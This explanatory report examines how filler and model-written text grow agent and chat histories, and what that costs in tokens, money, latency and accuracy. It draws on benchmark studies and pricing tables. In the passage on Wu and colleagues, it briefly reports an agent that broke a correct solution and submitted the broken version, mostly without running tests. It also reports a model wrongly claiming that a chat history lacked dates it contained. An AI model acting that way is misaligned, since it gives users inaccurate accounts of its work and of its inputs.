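Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an agent whose history contained more reasoning than tool results. SHERLOC finds the code responsible for a bug and explains the cause, but leaves the repair to another agent. It has four tools, for viewing files, searching the code, listing files and tracing imports, and at most 20 steps. With a Qwen3 reasoning model of 235 billion parameters, an average run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, took 4.7 steps and contained:

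- 19,500 tokens of reasoning
- 9,000 tokens of tool output
- 4,500 tokens of input messages

On these figures, reasoning made up 59% of the text, tool output 27% and input messages 14%. The percentages are approximate because the three amounts add up to 33,000 tokens, while the paper gives an average total of 28,600. The paper also doesn't list tool calls or the final answer separately, so the reasoning figure may include them. Even so, these uncertainties probably don't account for the whole gap between reasoning and tool output.

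SHERLOC wrote more on harder bugs without taking many more steps. From the bugs that human annotators rated easiest to those they rated hardest, the average number of steps rose 23%, from 4.22 to 5.21, while total tokens rose 65%, from 21,300 to 35,100. Across all runs, each additional step was associated with about 7,000 more tokens.

### Why the shares differ so much

Reasoning explains the largest difference in output. If a model reasons before every action, half or more of its output can be reasoning. Gemma Instant writes no reasoning tokens, so tool calls dominate its output even when they are short. A high share of tool calls therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent writes long ones.

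Tool results vary even more in length. On GAIA, Gemma Thinking's web page fetches returned 67 tokens on average. On SWE-bench Pro, the file-reading tool returned 2,232 tokens per call to Qwen Instant and 2,519 to Qwen Thinking. An agent that writes 500 tokens before each call would produce most of the new text when fetching those web pages, but less than a fifth of it when reading those files.

The kind of text an agent adds to the history also changes during a run. In several configurations on DABStep and SWE-bench Pro, reading and searching made up about 60% to 80% of tool calls in the first quarter of the run and almost none in the last. Reading brings in outside text, while editing requires the model to write code into the tool call, so the model's share would tend to look too low in a log that stops early. Text added early is also re-sent in more calls, so a count of re-sent tokens gives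 extra weight to the files and search results from the beginning.

An agent that keeps retrying a failed action can fill the window with commands and error messages. On ADE-Bench, Gemma Instant tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. Each failure added an edit command and an error message to the history. The results of all attempts, including the few successes, averaged about 120 tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute the extreme step counts on this benchmark mainly to these retries. The model wrote much of that text, and little of it could have helped later, but it was not conversational filler, so a system prompt that banned greetings and recaps would not have stopped the loop.

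The harness also changes the totals. Xu and colleagues compared six sets of tools across 11,700 runs with three models, keeping the agents' capabilities as similar as possible. One version replaced tool calls with blocks of Python code, so an agent could write a short loop that searched many files and changed matching lines in one step. Agents using this version solved about as many tasks as agents with only a command line, but with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. A scratchpad tool, however, had little effect on how the agents behaved. The share of the window that a model's own text fills in Claude Code may therefore differ in another harness, even for the same model and task.

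SHERLOC combines several of these conditions. Its model reasons at length, its tools return bounded extracts, and it stops before any repair begins. Claude Code, by contrast, reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes the task. Another difference is that Yuan and colleagues give reasoning as a share of the model's output, whereas the 59% for SHERLOC is a share of all the text in the run.

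### How much of it is filler?

No published study appears to measure how much of a chat or agent history is filler. The logs record who wrote the text and what type it was, but that isn't enough to tell whether deleting it would lose anything.

Reasoning, for example, is often the largest part of an agent's output, but much of it may be necessary. When Tamoyan and colleagues replaced a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model in SHERLOC with its non-reasoning counterpart, the share of faulty files it ranked first fell from 74.0% to 10.2%, and 87% of runs produced no valid answer. This rules out treating all reasoning as filler, but it doesn't show that every reasoning token was useful, and it covers only one family of models and one tool protocol.

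Borisov and colleagues come closest to isolating filler by counting surplus characters, but they use only standalone prompts that call for short answers. Their measure doesn't estimate filler in a conversation where the user wants a detailed explanation, or show which parts of that explanation will be needed later.

Existing data can suggest an upper range for filler in agents' messages. Suppose the model writes 40% of the new text in a run, and messages make up 29.6% of what it writes, the highest share for Qwen Instant. Messages then account for about 12% of the growth in the history, which is the most that filler in messages could add. With Gemma Instant's highest share, 12.2%, the limit would be about 5%. These limits are based on averages and exclude filler in reasoning, so an individual agent could exceed them.

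The invoice example falls within that range. Going by its word count, about 120 of the 200 tokens in the agent's final report were filler, and the 40-token announcement from step 1 brings the total to 160. That is 19% of what the agent wrote, 8% of what the run added to the history and 3% of the history at the end.

### How much room does filler take?

Since nobody has measured filler's share directly, the calculation below uses invented figures. It assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, with 40,000 reserved for the system prompt, the tool definitions and the reply in progress. The number of turns or steps that fit is

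N = (W − R) / g

rounded down, where W is the size of the window, R the reserved part, and g the number of tokens that each turn or step adds.

In the chat, each user question is 100 tokens long and each model reply is 600, of which 200 are filler. In each step of the agent run, tools return 1,500 tokens and the model writes 500, of which 150 are filler. In both cases, the full history stays in the context window.

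| | Added each time | Filler | Fits with filler | Fits without filler |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chat | 700 tokens | 200 tokens | 228 turns | 320 turns |
| Agent run | 2,000 tokens | 150 tokens | 80 steps | 86 steps |

Filler makes up about a third of the model's text in both the chat (33%) and the agent run (30%). But removing it makes room for 92 more turns in the chat and only six more steps in the agent run, because the agent run also adds tool results to the window, which makes filler a smaller share of the total. If f is filler's share of everything added, removing it lengthens the conversation or run by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). This gives a gain of 40% in the chat, where f is 29%, and 8% before rounding in the agent run, where f is 7.5%.

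At ShareChat's average of 1,250 tokens per turn, 160,000 tokens would hold 128 turns. The artificial chats in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a benchmark of long-term memory, average 144 messages from each side in a 128,000-token conversation. That is about 890 tokens per pair of messages, so 160,000 tokens would hold about 180 turns. The average published conversation has fewer than five turns, so 40% more room would make no practical difference to it.

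Agents are more likely to run out of room. The example's 2,000 tokens per step is close to what Yuan and colleagues recorded for Gemma Thinking on ADE-Bench, which was 37,200 tokens over 18 steps, or about 2,070 per step including the starting text. Qwen Instant on SWE-bench Pro added at most about 1,300 tokens per step but averaged 62 steps. At SHERLOC's rate of about 7,000 tokens per additional step, 160,000 tokens would cover only 22 steps, just above its limit of 20.

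The longest runs that Yuan and colleagues recorded used up to 171,000 tokens, which would have filled the available space in this example. With the example's mix of text, deleting all the filler from such a run would have postponed the limit by a few steps. A larger window doesn't change the proportions. With 1 million tokens and the same reserve, the chat would last 1,371 turns with filler and 1,920 without it, and the agent run would last 480 steps with filler and 518 without it.

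## What does the extra text cost in money and time?

Most conversations never fill the context window, but every token in them still costs money. A provider bills a token as output when the model writes it, and as input in each later call that includes it. Output costs more per token, but in a long enough conversation, rereading the text costs more than writing it. Caching discounts repeated input, so most chats and agent runs end before that point.

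### The bill for a repeated habit

Suppose a conversation has n turns with one model call each, and the model writes f tokens of filler in every turn. It writes the filler of turn k once and receives it as input in the n − k turns that follow. Over the whole conversation, this comes to

tokens written = f · n

tokens reread = f · n(n − 1)/2

The amount of filler the model writes grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the amount it rereads grows with roughly the square of that number. If the conversation lasts twice as long, the model writes twice as much filler and rereads about four times as much.

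Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 filler tokens a turn for 50 turns cost $0.10 to write (5,000 tokens) and $0.49 to reread without a cache (122,500 tokens). Rereading a token five times costs as much as writing it once. Across the whole conversation, the total cost of rereading doesn't equal the total cost of writing until turn 11, because filler from later turns has been reread fewer times.

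With caching, the first call that includes a new token pays to store it, and later calls pay a much lower price to reuse it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens for a cache write that lasts five minutes and $0.20 for a cache read. The cost of rereading becomes

f · (n − 1) · write price + f · (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 · read price

In the 50-turn example, cache writes and cache reads each cost about $0.024, or $0.048 in total. That is a tenth of the uncached figure and half the cost of generating the filler. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of turns, still with 100 filler tokens per turn.

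| Turns | Writing | Rereading, no cache | Rereading, cached |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | $0.020 | $0.018 | $0.005 |
| 50 | $0.100 | $0.490 | $0.048 |
| 100 | $0.200 | $1.980 | $0.147 |
| 200 | $0.400 | $7.960 | $0.494 |

With the cache, the cost of rereading filler overtakes the cost of writing it at turn 154. The average published chat has fewer than five turns, so most of its filler cost comes from writing. In a five-turn chat with 100 filler tokens a turn, writing the filler costs one cent, and rereading it without a cache costs 0.4 cents. No single user would notice this, and someone on a flat subscription wouldn't be charged for it. But at list prices, a company with a million such chats a day would spend $10,000 a day on writing the filler.

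### Cache prices and their conditions

The next table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard prices in dollars per million tokens, with Anthropic's cache prices based on its five-minute cache. The last column shows how many later calls have to include a token before rereading it has cost as much as generating it.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Later calls |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
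| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 39 |

For every model in the table, output costs five times the input price and a cache write costs 1.25 times the input price. Only the ratio for cache reads varies. A cache read costs a tenth of the input price for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and most of Anthropic's older models, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

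The discount applies only until the cache expires. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes, which suits an agent that calls the model every few seconds better than a person who stops to think. If the user in the 50-turn example always took longer than five minutes to reply, every call would store the whole history again, and rereading the filler would cost $0.61, more than with no cache. A one-hour cache, which costs $8 per million tokens to write on Opus 5.5, would reduce this to about $0.06 if the user always replied within the hour.

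Some models also cost more per token when the input is long. For prompts above 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices of GPT-6 Astra and raises the output price by half. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that threshold. Other Claude models from version 4.6 onwards have no surcharge, so Anthropic bills a 900,000-token request at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one.

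Filler that triggers a surcharge like this can cost more than its own tokens, because the surcharge also applies to the useful text. The invented agent run from the previous section adds 2,000 tokens per step, 150 of them filler. If its system prompt and tool definitions take up 30,000 tokens, its input on GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens at step 123, instead of step 132 without the filler. Each of the nine calls in between costs about 30 cents more than it otherwise would, or nearly $3 in total, while all the filler up to that point cost about $1 to write. A harness that shortens the history before it reaches the limit avoids the surcharge.

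### Where an agent's money goes

In an agent run, the number of calls depends on the number of steps, so a single user request can build up as many rereads as a very long chat. Over 80 steps on Opus 5.5, with caching throughout, the run in this example would cost about $3.45:

- $1.71 for cache reads
- $0.94 for cache writes
- $0.80 for output

The filler accounts for $0.39 of the bill, $0.24 for writing it and $0.15 for rereading it. That is 11% of the bill, although filler makes up only 7.5% of the text the run adds to the history. Its share of the bill is larger because the model writes all of it at the output price, while most of the other text comes from tools and is never billed as output.

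Costs measured in real runs fall in the same order. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each bug four times in OpenHands, an open-source harness that kept the full history. The researchers published a breakdown of spending by phase only for Sonnet 4.5. Cache reads were its largest cost in every phase of the work, from setup to the final checks.

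Their paper also compares agents with simpler uses of a model, but its figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, agentic coding takes 1,000 times as many tokens as either code reasoning or code chat. The body gives more specific figures of 3,500 times for a single-round reasoning problem and 1,200 times for a conversation about code. Fixing a bug in a large project requires far more reading than answering a question about a short piece of code, so these ratios don't measure waste.

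Whether cache reads or output cost more depends on both the agent and the model's prices. Bai and colleagues write that an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cache read. That matches the GPT-5 prices in their appendix, but for Sonnet 4.5 the ratio is 50. Cache reads therefore cost more than output once Sonnet 4.5 has reread more than 50 cached tokens for each token it writes. In the Claude Code runs that Yuan and colleagues recorded, total input averaged between 54 and 560 times output, so most such runs would exceed that ratio. The ratio is 100 for Opus 5.5 and 200 for Fable 5.2, so with either model, a run at the lower end of that range would cost more in output than in cache reads.

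In Anthropic's example of a coding session, output makes up $0.30 of the $0.35 token charge. The example assumes 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output tokens, which is between three and four input tokens for each output token. An agent that makes dozens of calls takes in far more input per output token, so the example is a misleading guide to output's share of its cost.

#### Does a more expensive run work better?

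Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell in the runs with the most output. The expensive runs also contained more repeated views and edits of the same files.

The result shows that a higher bill is a poor sign of better work. For the same model and the same bug, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, on average. But this doesn't prove that extra text causes failure. An agent that misunderstands a bug early may both write more and fail, and limiting its output would not correct the misunderstanding.

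Some models use far more tokens than others for the same work. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and the models kept roughly the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved. If nearly all the extra tokens were cache reads, they would add about $0.45 per task at Sonnet 4.5's cache-read price of $0.30 per million tokens. Users also can't rely on the agent to predict the cost. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use before starting, the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models tended to underestimate.

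#### A bill from one long session

A post on Google's developer forum, *Agent’s own prior output is the #1 uncached cost driver at 35.2%*, analyses an eight-day session of 2,422 steps in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to the post, the agent's text made up only 1.6% of the cost when the agent wrote it, but 21.3% when it came back as uncached input.

The 1.6% figure is too low because the post prices output tokens the same as uncached input tokens, although it does discount cached input to a tenth. The table corrects this by pricing output at five times input, the ratio Anthropic and OpenAI use. Google's ratio may differ.

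| | Tokens | Share of cost in the post | Share with output at five times input |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Uncached input | 44.2 million | 60.6% | 56.9% |
| Cached input | 276.0 million | 37.8% | 35.6% |
| Output | 1.2 million | 1.6% | 7.5% |

The 21.3% figure has a different problem, because the post applied a percentage measured on new tokens to all uncached input. The agent's messages made up 35.2% of new tokens, the text that entered the history for the first time. But there were only about 3.3 million new tokens, compared with 44.2 million uncached ones. Most of the uncached input was old history that the service had to process again after losing its cache, and the post doesn't say how much of that history the agent had written.

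On the corrected figures, the agent's messages accounted for 1.5% of the bill the first time they returned as input. Rereading them after that cost more, but how much more depends on their share of the history. If that share was also 35.2%, rereading them made up about a third of the bill, which would be more than claimed in the post. If the harness regularly replaced old messages with summaries, rereading them could have cost much less.

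The session is better evidence of what cache misses cost. Misses occurred in 207 steps (8.5%), and the service reprocessed about 131,000 tokens each time. The total was 27 million tokens at the full input price, about 35% of the corrected bill. Filler raises the cost of each miss in proportion to its share of the history, but the misses cost this user far more than the filler could have.

### Why most of the delay comes from writing

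Over a long run, rereading text can cost more money than writing it, but writing nearly always takes longer. This is because decode produces tokens one at a time, while prefill processes many at once and, with a cache, only has to process the new ones.

Yuan and colleagues timed prefill and decode for their two open-weight models on a server with two NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs. With enough memory to keep every agent's cache, decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time and prefill took the rest. The model was also the slowest part of the system. Tools took 2% to 29% of the total running time, with the largest share on GAIA's web-based tasks.

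Filler therefore causes delay mainly while the model is writing it. In one of their tests, Qwen3.6-27B wrote about 30 tokens per second for each of 15 agents running at once. At that speed, the 200 tokens of filler in the previous section's chat example would add almost seven seconds to each reply. In the agent example, 150 filler tokens in each of 80 steps would add 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to the run. Rereading takes far less time, since prefill in the same test averaged half a second per request for all the new text.

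The delay also depends on where the filler appears. Chat applications usually display a reply as the model writes it, so an opening remark delays the answer, while a reader who already has the answer can ignore a closing recap. An agent that announces its next action before making the tool call delays that action. A recap at the end of a run delays only what has to wait for the run to finish.

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, chose output tokens as their main measure of cost for this reason. They acknowledge that total input can grow enormous, but argue that with good caching the time spent writing matters most. (The title refers to employees who run up token use to meet company targets for AI adoption, a practice the researchers call pointless.)

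Their experiment also shows how much an agent can write after its program is already correct. They gave five models 100 programming-contest problems with all the tests available, then ran every intermediate version of each program to find the first that passed. In Python, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters typically needed 1,820 tokens to reach a correct program and then wrote another 3,628. Some of the extra tokens went to tidying working code or trying to make it faster. In one case the agent broke a correct solution and submitted the broken version. GPT-5.5 typically needed 606 tokens and then wrote 42 more, little beyond the required message that it was done.

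These extra tokens are mostly reasoning and code, and an instruction to stop once the tests pass would not always prevent them. In 43 of the 44 cases where Gemma solved a problem without getting a passing test result, it had never run the tests.

### The cost of a long cache

The timings above depend on the server keeping every cache in memory. A longer history needs a larger cache, and the model reads that cache for every new token it generates. Filler from early in a conversation therefore slows down later output a little, even when the model doesn't have to process it again.

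Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation*, work out how this burden grows. The relevant operation is self-attention, in which the model weighs each token against those before it. If every turn adds L tokens, the history at turn t has tL tokens, and processing it from scratch takes attention work proportional to (tL)². Over T turns, this adds up to

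L² · (1² + 2² + … + T²) ≈ L² · T³/3

Without a cache, a conversation twice as long needs eight times as much attention work. With a cache, the model computes attention only between the L new tokens and the tL tokens in the history, so the total attention work grows with T² and doubling the length multiplies it by four. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Jung and colleagues point out that caching saves computation but uses more memory. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of layers in the model, and thousands of simultaneous sessions can fill a server's memory.

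Belcak and colleagues measured what this costs a company that runs its own servers. They ran three open-weight models on H100 GPUs (eight for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6) and varied the largest context the server would accept. For each setting, they sent requests of random lengths up to that maximum and had the model write exactly 1,024 tokens per request. They then increased the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total output. The input was already in the cache, so the test measured only the generation of output.

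With a maximum of 16,000 tokens instead of 256,000, the same hardware generated 3.6 times as many tokens per second for GLM, 5.6 times as many for Kimi and 7 times as many for Qwen. These ratios are for the whole server. Each user's replies would speed up by less, because part of the gain comes from serving more people at once. When the researchers ran several smaller models on a desktop machine, one request at a time, the delay between tokens roughly doubled from the shortest context to the longest.

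Filler accounts for only a small part of this difference. If all the histories on a server shrank by 7.5%, filler's share of what the example agent adds, the effect would be like lowering the maximum from 256,000 tokens to about 237,000. If cost rises linearly between the two measured sizes, each output token would cost 6% to 7% less to produce. For the chat example, where filler makes up 29% of the text, the saving would be 22% to 27%, but hardly any chats grow long enough for it to apply. Belcak and colleagues get much larger reductions by regularly replacing the whole history with a summary.

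Most customers don't see this cost directly, because a flat price per token averages it over short and long requests. People with short conversations may therefore be subsidising those with long ones. OpenAI's surcharge above 272,000 tokens passes some of the cost on to the customers who send long requests.

#### When the caches no longer fit

The effect is much larger if the server runs out of memory and has to delete caches it still needs. Yuan and colleagues caused this by running more Qwen3.6-27B agents at once on the same hardware.

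| Benchmark | Agents at once | Input found in cache | Tokens written per second, per request | Prefill per request |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Terminal-Bench | 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 | 0.5 s |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 | 2.2 s |
| Terminal-Bench | 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 | 3.5 s |
| DABStep | 5 | 98.5% | 34.1 | 0.4 s |
| DABStep | 10 | 25.2% | 22.2 | 1.1 s |
| DABStep | 15 | 26.6% | 14.8 | 3.1 s |

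When the number of agents running Terminal-Bench at once rose from 15 to 20, the share of input found in the cache fell from 99% to 17%. Prefill, the step that processes the input, took over four times as long but still made up less than a tenth of each request's time. Most of the added delay came from slower writing. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the server rereading some agents' histories while writing for others.

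Some of the slowdown would have occurred anyway, since each agent gets less processor time when 20 share it than when 15 do. But with 15 agents, the server generated 30.1 tokens per second on Terminal-Bench, where the caches fit, and only 14.8 on DABStep, where they did not. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that losing the caches caused much of the slowdown.

Shorter histories would delay the collapse without preventing it. If each agent's cache were 7.5% smaller, memory that holds 15 caches would hold 16. That could help a server running exactly 16 agents, but the caches of 20 agents would still not fit.

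### When several agents read the same text

So far, each token has had a single reader, the model that wrote it. In a system of several agents, one agent's output can enter the histories of many others, and each of them rereads it in every later step. If m agents each make s calls with a message of f tokens in their history, the total cost of the message with caching is

f · output price + m · f · [write price + (s − 1) · read price]

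Suppose a planning agent sends five worker agents a plan that contains 300 tokens of filler, and each worker then makes 20 calls. On Opus 5.5, the filler costs 0.6 cents to write and 1.3 cents to reread. With only one worker, rereading would cost less than 0.3 cents. Most of the rereading cost comes from cache writes, which are charged separately for each worker if its prompt begins with its own instructions. Four cache writes cost as much as writing the text, so with four workers, the filler's total cost doubles after one call each.

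Agents that take turns in a shared discussion lose even more of the benefit of caching. If every call adds 100 tokens of filler that all later calls include, the model rereads 78,000 tokens of filler whether one agent makes 40 calls or four agents make ten each. With caching, this costs 3.4 cents for the single agent but 8.8 cents for the four, because each has to store the others' messages in its own cache. If the agents use the same model, the harness can avoid much of the extra cost by putting the shared discussion first in every prompt and each agent's own instructions last, so that they can all use one cache.

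In such a discussion, the total also grows with the square of the number of agents. Twice as many agents write twice as much per round, and each message has twice as many readers. Doubling both the agents and the rounds multiplies the rereading by about 16.

Bai and colleagues cite two studies of multi-agent systems, by Salim and colleagues (2026) and Wang and colleagues (2025), as consistent with their finding that input outweighs output. But using more agents doesn't always mean more rereading. If a subagent in Claude Code reads and writes 30,000 tokens in its own window and returns a 1,700-token report, the main agent doesn't carry the other 28,300 tokens, including any filler in them, through the rest of its run. Any filler in the report still stays in the main agent's history.

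Delegation can still be slow. In Yuan and colleagues' GAIA runs, a subagent call took five to fifteen minutes on average, depending on the model, and the main agent had to wait until it finished. Any filler the subagent writes lengthens that wait, even if the main agent never receives it.

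## Does a longer history by itself make answers worse?

A longer history can make answers worse even when the added text is blank, but how much worse depends on the task. Recent models can find a single fact in half a million tokens, but they become unreliable at much shorter lengths when they have to follow a series of changes or combine information from many places. Most chats never get long enough for this to matter much, but many agent runs do.

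### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system found that didn't contain it, so they were still on topic. The researchers varied where the answer passage appeared in the input. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo (16K) answered correctly.

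| Passages | Average input, in tokens | Answer in first passage | Answer near the middle | Answer in last passage |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 1,476 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,946 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,419 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

The model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly from memory, with no passages. It did worse than that when the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages. Length alone had little effect in this test. When the answer was in the last passage, accuracy stayed at about 63% as the input tripled. Other models were less sensitive to position. For Claude 1.3, accuracy at the best and worst positions among 20 passages differed by only about four percentage points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

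Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for this pattern. One was that most language models process text in one direction, so they read the passages before they reach the question. Putting the question both before and after the material raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst result from 45.6% to 100% on a simpler task, looking up a code in a list of 300, but made little difference on the Wikipedia questions. Training on instructions didn't explain the pattern either, since a 30-billion-parameter model showed it both before and after that training.

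*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes a different cause, that training seldom teaches a model that important information can be anywhere in a long text. The paper reports that training a small Mistral model on questions whose answers depended on short segments of long inputs largely fixed the problem. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from training.

The models of 2023 did worse with facts in the middle of a long input, but later tests show that this isn't a fixed rule. *HELMET* (2024) tested longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that works on search for AI applications, describes tests of 18 models in which a fact's position made no notable difference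 to a simple lookup.

### How an early instruction moves

In a conversation, every new reply puts more text between an early instruction and the end of the input. Suppose a user's first message asks the model to give all prices in euros, and the system prompt and tool definitions before it take up 20,000 tokens. As in the earlier chat example, each user message is 100 tokens and each reply is 600, of which 200 are filler. The depth in the table is the share of the input up to and including the instruction.

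| Turn | Total input | Position of the instruction | Tokens after it | Depth | Depth without filler |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 20,100 | 20,001–20,100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 26,400 | 20,001–20,100 | 6,300 | 76% | 82% |
| 30 | 40,400 | 20,001–20,100 | 20,300 | 50% | 58% |

By turn 30, the instruction has moved from the end of the input to the middle. The model wrote 17,400 of the 20,300 tokens that follow the instruction, including 5,800 tokens of filler. Without the filler, the instruction would still be more than 14,000 tokens from the end.

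The instruction's relative position depends as much on the amount of text before it as on the replies after it. With a system prompt of only 1,000 tokens, the same instruction would be in the first half of the input by turn 3 and 5% of the way in at turn 30. That position would have been good for GPT-3.5 Turbo but might have been bad for the models in *HELMET*. Both studies measured whether models could find a fact, not whether they would keep following an instruction, so they are only indirect evidence about the request for euros.

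### Adding length without adding difficulty

Long tasks are often harder too, so a low score on a long input doesn't show that length caused it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to keep the difficulty constant. They divided short problems into facts and a question, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the gap with unrelated essays. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied out the facts and the question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems in a separate test, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

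The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. For two small open models, they also masked the filling, so the model couldn't read it and only the distance between the facts and the question remained. The next table gives accuracy without filling, followed by the change in percentage points with a 30,000-token gap.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
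| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 (−50.0) | 66.0 (−34.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| School maths | 86.1 (−19.6) | 64.5 (−15.1) | 87.8 (−7.0) | 83.2 (+6.2) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 (−21.1) | 53.8 (−11.8) | 82.4 (−1.0) | 81.9 (−3.9) |
| Short programs | 57.3 (−50.0) | 34.8 (−7.9) | 68.3 (−3.1) | 86.0 (−1.8) |

Distance between the facts and the question was enough to greatly reduce the accuracy of the small models, Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost much less, and Gemini got better at school maths. Even when the facts were next to the question, putting 30,000 spaces ahead of both reduced accuracy by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Du and colleagues link the losses to the positions that models encounter in training.

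The design isolates length well, but it is unrealistic. Thirty thousand spaces in a row are far more unusual than a chat history, and a model may do worse on them partly because such inputs are rare in its training data. The experiment shows that length can hurt performance even without distracting content, but not how many points a model would lose with 30,000 tokens of ordinary conversation.

Chroma's researchers used more natural text, keeping one fact and one question the same and varying only the amount of surrounding material. All 18 models became less reliable as the input grew, and they got worse faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the fact. In another test, models answered 306 questions about a long chat history, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Claude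 models had the largest gap, mainly because they more often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't contain two dates that were there.

The chat-history test is closer to real use, but it changes two things at once. The short version is 99.7% shorter, and the model no longer has to find the relevant parts. The test therefore measures how an entire unneeded history affects answers, which is a much larger effect than that of the filler in it.

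### At what lengths do recent models lose accuracy?

A longer history by itself now does little harm to simple lookups, even when it is longer than nearly any conversation. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Even at that length, the leading commercial models scored close to the maximum on tests of recall, where the answer is stated somewhere in the text.

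Models did much worse when no passage stated the answer. In one group of tasks, the model had to track a state through many changes, such as the positions of balls under swapped cups or the contents of a file after a series of edits. At 512,000 tokens, leading models were often no better than a naive strategy at following cups, piles of coins or orders to buy and sell shares. Part of this is due to the difficulty of the task rather than length itself, because a longer input contains more changes and missing one can make the final answer wrong. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code, which a real agent could use.

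A second group of tasks avoids this problem. The model had to learn a pattern from examples, for instance by reading a chess player's past games and predicting the next move. A longer input contains more examples, so the task should get easier. Accuracy sometimes improved up to a moderate length, but it declined at long lengths. Across both groups, the largest drop between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens was 80%.

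In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models' average scores for input lengths up to 128,000 tokens with their averages for lengths up to 1 million. The overall score fell by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the larger drops overstate the effect of length, because the researchers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window.

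The type of task mattered here too. When the average included lengths up to 1 million, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 98.3 on learning from examples, but its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7. Recall was near-perfect in *LEAPS*, but the retrieval test in *ATLAS* is harder because the model has to pick out one request from a long conversation that contains several similar ones.

Losses also appear well below 128,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss between the two lengths was 10.4 percentage points. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points each, and one model lost nothing. For most of the 26 models, the share of invented answers rose with length.

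No single number of tokens marks the point where a model becomes unreliable, because difficulty also depends on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on its basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but performance at that length collapsed for all of them as the tasks became harder.

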